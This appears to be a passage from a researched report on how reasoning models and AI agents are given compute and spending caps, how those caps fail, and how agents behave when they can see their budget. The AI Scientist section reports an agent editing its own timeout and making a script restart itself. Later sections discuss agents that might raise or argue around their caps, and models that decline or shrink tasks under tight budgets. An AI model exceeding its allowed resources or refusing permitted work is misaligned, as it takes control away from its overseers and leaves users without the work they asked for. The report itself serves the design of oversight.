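The first term is the value of stopping now. The second is the value of continuing for one more step of length Δ*t* and then acting optimally, averaged over the qualities *q*′ that the step may lead to. The program calculates these values backwards from the latest time it might stop.

Looking more than one step ahead can change the decision about whether to stop. Suppose an answer's quality is 0.4 and each further step subtracts 0.1 from the final score. In half of all runs, quality rises to 0.5 after one more step and to 0.9 after a second, while in the other half it stays at 0.4. One more step raises average quality by only 0.05, so a program that looks only one step ahead stops immediately and scores 0.4. A better policy is to take one step and continue only if quality has risen. This scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7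 in half of the runs and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 in the rest, an average of 0.5.

Hansen and Zilberstein's rule uses the current quality of a run's answer to predict how the run will progress. But two runs with equally good answers may have different prospects if one has just improved sharply and the other has been stuck for an hour. Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, instead stored the whole path in a tree. Each branch records one course that past runs have taken, with the probability of each next step.

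They tested the trees on programs for planning delivery routes and for scheduling jobs on a machine. For routing, they built the profiles from 1,000 runs and tested them on 500 new problems, and for scheduling, they used 10,000 runs and 5,000 new problems. They varied the price of computing from zero to prohibitive and compared each method with stopping at the best point in hindsight.

| Profile | Worst result, routing | Worst result, scheduling |
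|---|---|---|
| Average curve | 68% of the best possible | 95% |
| Table using present quality only | 13% | 7% |
| Tree using the whole path | 93% | 99% |

The table did worse than the much simpler average curve because it didn't distinguish runs that had levelled off from runs that were still improving, so it often let the program run far too long. When there was no penalty for computing time, all the methods did equally well, since the best policy was never to stop. An agent with an open-ended goal and no penalty for effort is in the same position, and better monitoring would not make it stop.

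### Cutting off a language model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it may use up its token budget before it gets to the answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted several open models between 10% and 90% of the way through their usual reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, and made them answer. Answers were mostly more accurate when the interruption came later, so the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms.

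The models were less good at stopping. When their reasoning was cut off early on a hard problem, they often continued it in the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks they did this in code comments, even when the software had already opened the code block. A cap that counts only reasoning tokens therefore saves less than it seems to. When Wu and colleagues instead asked the models to hurry, some stopped reasoning within a few tokens, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%.

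Other researchers have trained models for interruption. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for the answer it reaches within one large budget, and treats a run that hits the limit as a failure. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, changed the reward:

1. The model writes eight chains of reasoning for each mathematics problem, each up to 8,000 tokens long.
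2. Software cuts every chain at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the model gives four short answers from each shortened version.
3. The chain's reward is a weighted average of its scores at the four budgets.

With equal weights, a reasoning chain that supports the right answer from 2,000 tokens onwards receives four times the reward of one that does so only at 8,000. Maximizing this reward roughly maximizes the area under the model's performance profile. Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, at 32 budgets up to 8,000 tokens.

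| Training | Average accuracy over all budgets | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| GRPO, a standard method | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, rewarding only the full budget | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| New method, rewarding all four budgets equally | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Rewarding early answers accounts for only about 1 point of the 3-point gain over GRPO. The rest came from other changes, including separate training in summarising unfinished reasoning. Rewarding early answers barely reduced performance at the full budget.

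Qi and colleagues judge a score using both the average at the same budget and the chain's own scores at earlier budgets. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026), which has the same aim, describes only the use of the average when it criticizes their method for ignoring how scores at different budgets are related.

Prompting can help without any training. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) had models produce many chains of reasoning. They cut the chains to equal lengths, then prompted the model with pairs in which one chain had led to a better answer than the other. They measured the effect with an "Anytime Index", the area under the curve of the best quality so far, scaled from 0 to 100. The index, averaged over trip planning, mathematics and science questions, rose by 1 to 11 points for all seven models tested.

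The index can overstate a model's performance because it keeps the best score from any earlier budget, even if later answers are worse. With ordinary prompting, GPT-oss-120B averaged 44.4 across the budgets but only 37.7 at the largest one. A user who let it think longer would often have got a worse answer, whereas the answers of an anytime algorithm in Dean and Boddy's sense should not get worse with more time.

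### When the cap is part of the training

Developers also cap reasoning during training to save money. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, found that this changes how a model behaves even after the cap is removed. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on mathematics with at most 4,000 tokens per attempt, then tested it on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition. The trained model was 34.8 percentage points more accurate than the original when both were limited to 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points less accurate when the limit was 64,000. At the higher limit, the original used about 27,000 tokens on average and the trained model used about 5,000.

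The trained model stops by itself, as a program penalized for using time would, but it stops early even on problems where more reasoning would have helped. Forcing it to continue did not recover the lost accuracy. On other tasks, stopping early did little harm. A version trained with 8,000 tokens cut its average output on a programming test from 38,300 tokens to 8,300 and lost 1 point of accuracy at the largest budget.

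Training under a cap gives a model lasting habits, because it rewards whatever succeeds under the cap. The cap in the previous section only removed some of a maximizer's plans and left its ranking of them unchanged. These habits seem to come from how training treats unfinished attempts. When Zavidnyi and colleagues made the model answer on reaching an 8,000-token cap, instead of scoring the attempt as a failure, the loss at 64,000 tokens shrank from 22.3 points to 1.6. The gain at 8,000 tokens disappeared too, probably because the model no longer had a reason to finish in time and the test did not force an answer. Rewarding answers at several budgets, as Qi and colleagues did, might keep the gain at small budgets while avoiding most of the loss at large ones, but they did not test their models beyond the largest budget used in training.

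### Putting a price on tokens

The stopping rule for computation has also reached language models. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, left the reasoning model as it was and added a small component that decides after each paragraph whether to stop. They trained this component to maximize

accuracy − λ × tokens used

where λ is the price of a token. At λ = 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens must raise the chance of a right answer by at least one percentage point. To learn what stopping is worth, they cut past chains of reasoning after every paragraph and checked the answer that the model would have given there.

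With one 7-billion-parameter model, reasoning on easy school arithmetic became 59% shorter, while accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.0%. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, average length fell from 3,377 tokens to 1,325, and accuracy rose from 77.4% to 78.1%. On AIME problems, where long reasoning is useful, it became only 7% shorter. A single token budget would not have made such different cuts. But Ehab and colleagues report results for the length penalty that gave each method its best trade-off, so a user who has to choose the penalty beforehand may save fewer tokens.

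They also prove that stopping at a fixed level of confidence can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Two half-finished chains of reasoning may be equally likely to be right now, even though one is a step from the solution and the other is making no progress. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by forecasting how much the answer would improve with more tokens, which amounts to a performance profile for the run in progress. Abandoning unpromising chains cut computation by up to 26% compared with fixed budgets, at the same accuracy. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) points out that a controller trained for one price may need retraining when the price changes.

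*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the rule to agents, which reason before each action. Its controller stops the reasoning once the agent is likely enough to choose the action it would have chosen after reasoning in full. Waiting reduces the reward by a constant factor at each check. If that factor is 0.9, waiting for one more check is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of agreement by about a ninth, for example from 60% to 67%. A controller like this could save the sales agent many tokens on each email. It would not affect how many emails the agent sends, because the reduction applies to the reasoning before an action and the number of actions still depends on the goal.

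## How are spending and compute caps built into AI agents, and how do they fail?

A company that uses an AI agent sets limits in the scaffold because it usually can't retrain the model or add a controller to its reasoning. The scaffold adds up what the model uses and controls whether it is called again. The commercial designs of 2026 differ mainly in when they compare spending with the limit, which determines how far an agent can overspend and whether it has produced any results when it stops.

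Nearly all of these caps count only the cost of running the model. A $400 cap would limit the company's AI bill, but the agent could still spend as much on advertising as the company's card allows.

### A countdown and a ceiling

The countdown in Anthropic's advisory task budgets covers a whole job, however many requests it takes. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent has 100,000 tokens to check a program for security problems:

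1. The model thinks and writes a command, which takes 5,000 tokens. The countdown falls to 95,000.
2. The developer's software runs the command and returns a result of 2,800 tokens. The model reads it and writes another 4,000 tokens, which leaves 88,200.
3. The second command returns 1,200 tokens, and the model writes a final report of 6,000. It finishes with 81,000 tokens unused.

The developer's software resends the whole conversation with each request, but the countdown includes each piece of text only once. It therefore measures new work rather than the bill, because developers also pay, usually at a discount, for text the model rereads.

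The countdown can be wrong in either direction. When a conversation grows too long, the software may replace its older parts with a summary, a step that developers call compaction. Anthropic's server has no record of what the agent spent before that point, so the countdown returns to its full value unless the developer supplies the remaining amount. A developer who supplies it while also resending the full history makes the opposite mistake. The countdown then falls too fast, and the model wraps up early. (A budget that looks far too small can also lead the model to decline the task.)

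The enforced ceiling, the max_tokens setting, applies to each request separately and does not limit the number of requests. With a ceiling of 128,000 tokens, an agent that makes 50 requests could write up to 6.4 million tokens, regardless of its task budget.

### Stopping between requests

Anthropic's session budgets enforce a spending limit on a whole run. The developer sets a maximum cost when creating the session and cannot add one later. The platform totals the cost of all model calls at public list prices, including calls by subagents, which are additional agents that handle parts of the main agent's work. Between requests, it compares this total with the cap. The request that pushes the total over the cap still finishes, and then the platform pauses the session with its files and conversation intact.

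In a demonstration from July 2026, Avilla asked an agent for a brief on the market for software that monitors computer systems. The agent's instructions were to keep researching until it was confident that the brief was complete, and did not mention a budget. Avilla deliberately set a low cap of $0.10 for the session. In 14 seconds the agent made 11 tool calls, ten of them web searches, and the platform paused it at $0.12, before it had written any of the brief.

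Avilla then raised the cap to $5.00, and the session resumed where it had stopped. After many more searches and page visits, the agent wrote the brief and finished by itself. The whole session cost $1.83.

When the first stop came, the agent was working like a contract algorithm, which may have no answer if it is interrupted early. It wrote its file only at the end of the run, so a cap of $1.00 would probably have produced no brief either. If it had written a rough brief after its first ten searches and then improved it, it would have had something to deliver at $0.12. Stopping early does less harm in the leads task if the agent saves leads as it finds them, because each lead is useful on its own.

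The platform preserved the session, so the first 12 cents of research were not wasted, but they were useful only because Avilla paid for the rest. When work has no value until it is complete, its owner has a strong reason to raise the cap. After $1.50 of research and no brief, another 33 cents would buy a finished document.

The $5.00 cap did not affect this run, and any cap comfortably above $1.83 would have given the same result. It protected against a different kind of run, such as one in which an agent retries a failing test all night. The agent stopped because its instructions defined when the work was complete. An agent instructed to find as many leads as possible might have used the whole $5.00.

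Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, also checks a dollar limit after each response, because the token count that determines the cost arrives with the response. Spending can therefore exceed the limit by the cost of one response, plus whatever the subagents spend before the software stops them.

The toolkit can also limit the number of turns. A turn is one response from the model and any tool calls in it. In the documentation's example, an agent repairs a program in four turns: it runs the tests, reads the code, edits the code and reruns the tests, and reports the result. A limit of two turns would stop the agent before the edit, and a limit of three would stop it after the repair but before the report.

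### Out of budget but not finished

In April 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gained a command for setting a goal that it pursues over many turns. According to Willison's *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026), Codex continues until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. patleeman's *Codex /goal Implementation* (2026) lists four statuses in the original design: active, paused, budget-limited and complete.

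Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)* follows an example whose goal is to reduce a website's checkout delay to below 120 milliseconds.

1. At the start of a turn, the scaffold notes how many tokens the conversation has used so far.
2. After each tool call, it adds the tokens used since the last count to the goal's total.
3. When the total reaches the budget, the scaffold marks the goal as budget-limited. It inserts a message instructing the model to start no substantial new work and to summarize its attempts, its evidence, any obstacles and the best next step.
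4. The model finishes its turn, and the scaffold does not start another.

If the budget runs out when the delay has fallen from 180 to 130 milliseconds, Codex records the goal as budget-limited, not complete. A user who checks ten overnight jobs in the morning can then see which ones reached their goals.

The wrap-up message would have helped Avilla's agent, which had made 11 tool calls and had no chance to write anything down. But the message also makes the limit looser. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) calls the result a soft stop, because the current turn can finish and may include more model calls. The budget is enforced between turns, but during the last turn the model is only instructed to stop.

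OpenAI later added a firmer limit. *Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a single token count shared by the main agent and all its subagents. The scaffold aborts turns when the count reaches the limit. Developers can weight the tokens a model reads less heavily than those it writes, because reading is cheaper. With a weight of 0.1, a 100,000-token prompt uses 10,000 tokens of the budget.

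The scaffold also checks that the goal is active, budget remains, and no user message is waiting before it starts another turn without the user. If the previous automatic turn included no tool calls, the scaffold doesn't start a new one. Otherwise the model could use up the budget by repeatedly announcing what it was about to do.

All of this works best for a goal with a specific target. A goal's text is both the starting prompt and the test of completion, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends a single objective with a single stopping condition, "smaller than an open-ended backlog". Before marking a goal complete, the model must turn it into a checklist and find evidence for every item. It could do this for 150 leads but not for "as many leads as possible". That goal can properly end only when it is marked budget-limited or the user stops it.

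### Reserving the money first

A check after each call always allows the call that breaks the limit. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) avoids this with a small program that sets money aside before each call:

1. Count the tokens in the request.
2. Calculate the most that the call could cost, using the highest input price and the longest permitted reply.
3. Refuse the call if this amount exceeds the remaining budget. Otherwise reserve it.
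4. Make the call, record its actual cost and return the rest of the reservation to the budget.

The example is a customer's question about a delivery, with a budget of $0.02 and invented prices. The request has 1,200 tokens, each costing at most $8 per million, and the reply may have up to 250 tokens at $20 per million. The largest possible cost is therefore

(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146.

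The first reply costs $0.01, because some of the input qualifies for lower prices and the reply is shorter than the maximum. A second reply could again cost $0.0146, but only $0.01 remains, so the program stops.

The run never overspends, but it leaves half of its budget unused, even though a second reply might well have cost exactly the one cent that remained. The unused share shrinks as the budget grows. With $2.00, the same program would make calls until less than $0.0146 remained, under 1% of the budget.

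The controller cannot determine the cost of some calls. If a connection fails after the program has sent a request, OpenAI may still charge for the reply, so the program keeps the reservation and blocks the run permanently. Its budget also excludes storage and tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search, which can carry a charge for each use.

| Design | When it checks spending | What happens at the limit | Possible overrun |
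|---|---|---|---|
| Task budget | The model sees a countdown as it works | The model should wrap up | No fixed bound |
| max_tokens | During each request | The server cuts off the text | None within a request, but no limit on the whole run |
| Session budget | Between requests | The platform pauses the session | About one request |
| Codex goal budget | After each tool call | The model writes a summary, and no new turn starts | The rest of the turn |
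| Reservation before each call | Before each request | The program refuses the call | None, if the cost estimate holds |

### What overruns look like

The largest published collection of failures is in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026). Khan searched the public user reports of 21 open-source projects for building agents, using terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. Each project had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, a measure of popularity, and either offered a budget or token limit or had a user report with a cost overrun in its title.

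Of the 110 cases, 63 are confirmed overruns that users reported between 2023 and 2026. In another 28, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a limit was missing or broken. The rest are 14 requests for new budget features and 5 borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 into eight types.

| Type of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Retry loops: a step fails and the agent keeps repeating it | 27 |
| Poor cost reporting: spending is missing from the figures or wrong | 22 |
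| Growing context: each step adds to the text that the model must read | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No spending cap in the software | 12 |
| Delegation: several subagents spend at once | 11 |
| Settings for the model provider that the software silently discards | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflate the token count | 6 |

One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another spent $235 in four days when a coding agent kept compacting its conversation. In a third case, a single image encoded as text exceeded the model's context limit 31 times over. Maintainers often fixed such faults within a day or two. Khan found no case in which someone prevented the overrun before any user paid for it, but a collection of reported failures is unlikely to contain one.

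A second person relabelled the cases without seeing the first labels. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was high (0.837) for labels such as "fixed bug" and "feature request", but only 0.44 for the eight types of failure, so the counts in the table are rough. The 0.837 doesn't directly support the count of 63 confirmed overruns, because Khan used a different, coarser grouping to separate those from other cases.

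The catalogue does not show how common budget failures are. Khan chose projects and reports because they showed signs of such failures, did not count the runs that went well, and could not include closed commercial products. In a separate sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without searching for cost problems, 12 had similar reports. Only one person classified those reports, and the figure is a share of projects, so it does not show how likely a given run is to overrun. The evidence does show that overruns recur in software by many independent teams.

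Most of the failures are ordinary software faults. None of the eight types involves an agent trying to raise its own limit, though a search for words like "retry" and "cost" would probably have missed such cases. For a company choosing a cap today, an unmonitored loop is a more familiar danger than an agent determined to maximize its objective.

Khan also compared ways of limiting a retry loop. Three popular frameworks limited the number of steps, and two other tools checked spending after each call. All five exceeded a $0.02 limit in all 30 runs, while Khan's own program, which reserves money before each call, never did. Step limits performed worst in a related test, overshooting the spending cap by as much as 1,395%. Limiting steps doesn't cap spending because a single step can cost almost any amount.

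### When subagents share a budget

Suppose the sales agent has $400 and three subagents, each about to buy $150 of advertising. All three check the balance before the software records any purchase, so each sees $400 and buys, and together they spend $450. Every subagent followed the rule, but the cap failed because the software checked the balance and recorded the spending in separate steps, which let the others act in between.

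Khan reproduced this fault with three subagents that each made one call to a Claude model. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the versions that reserved money beforehand set aside 31.

| Way of sharing the budget | Budget | Runs that overspent | Average spending | Subagents that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 69 | 3 of 3 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 0 of 30 | 23 | 1 of 3 |
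| Separate share for each subagent | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Separate share for each subagent | 100 | 0 of 30 | 69 | 3 of 3 |

A lock lets only one subagent check and reserve money at a time. With a budget of 60, the first subagent reserved 31, which left 29, and the software refused the other two. A fifth version, with a locked counter in another programming language, gave the same pattern. Dividing the budget beforehand also prevented overspending, but each subagent received 20, less than the reservation for one call, so none did any work.

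Khan set the model to give nearly identical replies in all 30 runs, so the result of 30 out of 30 amounts to one demonstration repeated. It does not show that shared counters usually fail. The unsafe version overspends whenever three calls cost more than the budget, and would have passed the same test with a budget of 100.

Khan's preferred remedy uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that tries to use the same budget value twice. It keeps to the budget no better than a correct lock, but a programmer who forgets a lock gets no warning. The drawback is that Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. In one trial with a real agent framework and a $0.05 cap, the software completed 22 of 40 tasks, refused the other 18 and spent $0.0404.

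In Docker's tool, all agents that use the same named budget draw from one shared total. If each subagent received its own copy of the budget, an agent with a $5 limit could create ten subagents that together spend $50. The tool checks limits between turns, so a run can exceed them by whatever the current turn uses. If the tool has no price for a model, it displays a warning but counts the model's cost as zero, so the dollar cap won't stop that model unless the developer supplies a price.

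### Caps that start again

Even an accurate cap applies only to a particular unit of work, such as a request or a session, and many counters reset to zero when that unit ends. Docker's tool keeps its counters in memory, so they reset when the software restarts, even if the agent resumes a stored conversation that includes its earlier costs. A new session also gets a new budget.

In Anthropic's Agent SDK, spending adds up across the messages in a conversation, but clearing the conversation resets the budget. The turn count can reset sooner. If a user's message is still waiting when the agent reaches the turn limit, the software begins a new turn for that message and restarts the count.

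Codex keeps a goal's token total when the user pauses and resumes the goal or changes only its budget, but resets the total to zero when the user sets a new objective. The user can also remove the budget. The reset is sensible when the user has moved on to a different job, but it also means that the displayed total may cover only the latest version of a task.

Unused time can also carry over. Docker's limit counts only working time, so an agent with minutes left on Friday evening can use them the following week. The company needs a separate clock to enforce its deadline.

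A spending cap that resets with each run doesn't limit total spending unless the number of runs is also limited. If each run may spend at most *B* dollars, *n* runs can spend up to *nB*. Resets matter more when the agent keeps what it has learned, because repeated runs can then add up to one long run. Without memory, repeated runs may achieve little, since each one starts the same job again.

Take the advertising example in which the best plan for a budget of *B* dollars brings in 10√*B* leads. A run with $100 gets 100 leads. If four such runs have no memory, they may all find the same 100 people. If each run saves its contacts and notes on which ads have worked, the four together can do what one run with $400 would do:

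10√(100 + 100 + 100 + 100) = 200 leads.

After 100 runs, the agent has spent $10,000 and collected 1,000 leads without any run exceeding its cap. Tokens and working time add up across runs in the same way.

A cap on each run does not by itself limit what a series of runs spends in total. To limit the total, the company can restrict the number of runs, set an overall budget that no run resets, or halve the budget each time. Runs with budgets of $100, $50, $25 and so on never spend more than $200 altogether, however many there are.

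So it matters whether a person, a schedule or another program starts the next run. When a session reaches its budget, Anthropic's platform can notify a supervising program, which can then raise the cap or leave it unchanged. If that program adds $5 every time, the cap only determines how often the platform notifies it. Economists call a limit that somebody regularly relaxes a "soft budget constraint".

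Avilla recommends session budgets alongside the spending limits that customers can set for a whole organization or workspace. These broader limits cover many runs at once but are less precise. OpenAI warns that its project-wide limits may not take effect immediately and that its spending alerts do not stop requests.

### The AI Scientist and its timeout

The AI Scientist, a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote and ran code to test them, and described the results in a paper. In one run in 2024, its experiments hit a timeout, and the system tried to edit the code to allow more time instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it edited a script to make it keep starting itself. Sakana AI presented both episodes as "bloopers" and recommended a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach.

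The episode attracted attention because it resembled an old prediction that an AI with a difficult goal would try to remove the limits on its resources. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* cites a more ordinary explanation from Jimmy Koppel, who had examined the system. Nobody had tried to stop the system from editing its own code, and its coding tool worked by showing a language model an error message and asking for a fix. When the error was a timeout, extending the time limit was an obvious fix.

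The timeout also appears to have been in the experiment's code, which the AI Scientist was assigned to edit. In the version Sakana AI released, a separate program runs each experiment and enforces a time limit, and the published examples don't show the system changing that program. Those examples seem to come from an earlier version, so outsiders can't be certain how the limit worked. Most likely, the system changed one line of the code it was assigned to edit and had no instruction to treat that line differently from the others.

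The episode is therefore weak evidence that the AI Scientist sought resources. It is better evidence for keeping limits out of files the agent can rewrite, since an agent with that permission can remove a timeout through a misunderstanding as easily as on purpose.

### Keeping the budget out of the model's hands

Current designs mostly store the cap somewhere the model cannot write to. Avilla's cap is a setting on Anthropic's platform, and the developer changes it with a request from outside the session. In the original design of Codex goals, the model has three tools, which let it read a goal, create one when the user explicitly asks, and mark one complete. It can set a token budget when it creates a goal, but only the user or the scaffold can change the budget afterwards or pause and resume the work.

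Shi gives two reasons for dividing control this way. First, the record should be honest, so a model that has run out of budget should not be able to present that as success. Second, the user's wishes should take priority over the agent's continued work. A user can clear a goal at any time, and a user's message is handled before the next automatic turn.

Another reason to keep a binding cap out of the agent's control is its shadow price, which is how many more leads the agent could get if the cap were slightly higher. If an agent that maximizes leads can change the cap, raising it may be the easiest way to get more. An agent that can't change the cap has to look for gains elsewhere.

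Keeping the counter outside the model is useful even if the model isn't a maximizer. The AI Scientist may only have been fixing an error, and the subagents in Khan's test were following instructions. An outside counter works the same way in both cases, if its programmers wrote it correctly.

Keeping budget controls separate from the model works only if the agent's other permissions don't let it change or reset the budget. Docker's documentation includes an example of an agent that has a 15-minute limit and can run commands on the computer. Its budget is in a configuration file, and a new session starts with fresh counters. Unless a sandbox prevents it, the agent could in principle run a command to edit that file or start another session, even without a special tool for budgets.

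People also decide whether to extend a run partly based on what the model writes. In Codex, the wrap-up message prompts the model to summarize its progress and give the best next step, and a user will naturally read that summary before granting more tokens. In the leads task, the agent can't add $200 to its own budget, but it can use its summary to argue for the money. The company still controls the budget, but it needs evidence beyond what the agent provides to judge whether to change it.

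## What do agents do when they can see the budget running down?

An agent that can see its balance can plan around it. With $60 remaining on Thursday, the sales agent could skip an expensive ad and check the leads it already has. Researchers call this budget awareness, meaning that the agent knows how much of its budget is left and uses that knowledge to plan.

### Search agents with and without a tally

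Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied agents that answer hard factual questions by searching the web. Each agent had two tools, one for running a search and one for opening a page, and each tool had its own budget of calls. The run ended when the agent gave an answer or used up either budget. The main test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that need persistent searching. These are the averages per question for agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

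| Agent | Budget for each tool | Searches | Pages opened | Cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tally | 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ | 10.3% |
| No tally | 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ | 10.5% |
| No tally | 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ | 12.6% |
| Running tally | 10 | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ | 12.8% |

Raising the budget from 30 searches to 100 added about half a search per question. The agent was stopped by the cap of 30 on 9% of questions and never by the cap of 100. With 100 searches available, it typically stopped after 14, even though it had not found the right answer to seven questions in eight.

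The running tally came from a small addition called the Budget Tracker, which shows the agent after every tool result how many calls it has used and how many remain. The agent with the tally was as accurate on a budget of 10 calls as the agent without it was on a budget of 100, and it cost 31.3% less.

The saving depends on which rows one compares. At the same budget of 10, the agent with the tally made slightly more searches, opened nearly twice as many pages and cost 31% more. Its better results at this small budget came partly from using more of it.

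The gains in accuracy are small. At a budget of 100, the tally raised the BrowseComp score from 12.6% to 14.6%, each give or take about 1.2 points. The better evidence is that accuracy rose by 1 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three tests.

The Budget Tracker's opening instructions also recommend how the agent should work at each budget level. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once and open up to three pages. Below 30% it should send a single focused query, and below 10% it should make a call only if it has to. The experiment therefore tested showing the remaining budget together with advice on how to use it, and does not show what effect the figure would have alone.

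### When a cap becomes an amount to spend

Liu, Wang and colleagues treated the 86 unused searches as a fault to correct. In one experiment, the scaffold replied to each proposed answer with a message that budget remained and that the agent should search more before concluding. This continued until the agent had responded five times in a row without using its tools. Accuracy rose, but it soon levelled off for agents without a tally, while those with one kept improving as they used more of their budget.

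The researchers then built a fuller system, BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling):

1. The agent writes a plan as a checklist and revises it as it learns more and the budget shrinks.
2. When it proposes an answer, a checking step compares the answer with each condition in the question.
3. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, the checker accepts the answer, continues on the same path or switches to another.
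4. After accepting an answer, the system starts a fresh attempt with whatever budget is left.
5. When either budget runs out, a language model chooses among the accepted answers.

With a budget of 100 calls for each tool, BATS made 87.3 searches and opened 13.6 pages per question. It answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, about twice as many as the plain agent, but cost about $1.10 per question compared with the plain agent's 10 cents. A version that stopped at the first answer it had checked and accepted scored 18.7%, so continuing to search after that point added about six percentage points.

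The plain agent never reached the cap of 100, so the cap was only a safeguard. BATS uses up the same allowance because its programmers wrote a loop that ends only when the budget runs out. This is no evidence that Gemini would use every search without that loop.

A visible budget doesn't always have this effect. In tests of customer service for an online shop, an agent with the tally and a budget of 50 calls used an average of 6.82, compared with 6.59 for an agent without the tally. Once the agent has changed a customer's order, it has no use for the remaining calls.

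In a test of 500 software repairs with a budget of 50 calls, an agent that could see a running tally of its budget fixed 55.4% of the faults, compared with 36.8% without the tally. Both used about 46 calls. The budget was tight, and the agent with the tally probably did better because it could see the limit approaching and finish its repair in time, as a contract algorithm can when it is told its time limit in advance.

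Agents used up a large budget when the task had no obvious end and the prompt or scaffold presented unspent budget as a reason to continue. "As many leads as possible" sets no end point and also pushes the agent to continue. A company that doesn't want its agent to spend $400 needlessly could add that the money is a maximum and that leaving some unspent is fine. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not test such wording. Their tracker includes a reminder after every call to "make the best use of the available resources."

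### Overspending with the price in view

An agent that sees a running tally of its spending may still exceed its budget. In a study of priced tools by Liu, Tian and colleagues, agents had a budget of 50 units per task, and many overspent even though they saw every price. The study also tested agents that saw no prices, to measure how much the information helped.

| Model | Information | Average spending | Tasks over budget | Tasks solved |
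|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | None | 102.1 | 65.5% | 19.1% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | Prices and spending so far | 43.4 | 32.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT 5 nano | None | 145.8 | 75.3% | 18.1% |
| GPT 5 nano | Prices and spending so far | 38.1 | 12.4% | 48.5% |

Both models cut their spending by more than half when they could see how much they were spending. The remaining overruns came largely from retrying failed calls and from unproductive exploration. Both models are small, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

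The study's planner, INTENT, allows for retries. It simulates the rest of the job as if every call returned the intended result, then divides the price of each call by its estimated chance of success. A call that costs 10 units and works half the time counts as 20, because the agent will need two attempts on average. When INTENT blocks a call, it shows the agent the plan that would have overspent. With GPT 5 nano, the method raised the share of solved tasks from 48.5% to 76.0%, which was 93% of the tasks that could be solved within the budget.

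Other ways of enforcing the budget also prevented every overrun, but they solved fewer tasks than INTENT. With GPT 4.1 mini, INTENT solved 63.8% of tasks, BATS 53.0% and two simpler methods about 45%. The simpler methods stop an agent from overspending without making it much better at choosing what to buy.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at that choice more closely. They gave models 500 requests to describe people, products and other things, with a total of $10,000 for web searches, and varied the price of a search. At $50 each, for example, a model could afford 200 searches and had to decide which requests to use them on.

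When the prompt stated how many searches remained, most models searched less as the price rose but still went over budget. Among the open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the limit, while Llama and Mistral models hardly reacted to the price. Another version of the prompt gave the price, the total budget and the number of searches so far, and left the model to work out how many remained. For example, if the budget covered 200 searches at $50 each, a model that had made 120 had 80 left. None of the models kept its searches under control in that version. An agent may therefore need the prompt to state what remains in the exact form it will use, such as the number of searches left.

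The models also chose poorly which questions to search on. Some picked the single question where a search would help most, but their choices got worse as the budget allowed more searches. Searching didn't always help, either. When Wu, Lee and colleagues made the open model GPT-OSS-120B search every time, its answers became less accurate in 48 of the 150 cases where it had already done well without searching.

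The models' internal activity contained some of the missing information. The researchers trained a small classifier on each model's activity to predict whether the model needed help with a question, and gave the searches to the questions with the highest predictions. One Qwen model had, in effect, been using its searches on whichever questions came first. With searches for 40% of the questions, allocating them by the classifier's predictions raised its score from 0.74 to 0.78.

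### Stopping early and shrinking the task

Some agents react to a visible limit by doing too little. Anthropic warns that a Claude model may behave almost as if it were refusing a task when its token budget is clearly too small. If a developer allows 20,000 tokens for a coding job that needs hours of work, the model may decline the job, drastically reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before changing anything else.

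Refusing a task can be sensible when the budget is too small to finish it. An agent that can't finish a repair may do better to leave the code alone than to leave it half rewritten. But if the task is to find leads, a small budget should only mean fewer leads, so refusing would waste the whole budget.

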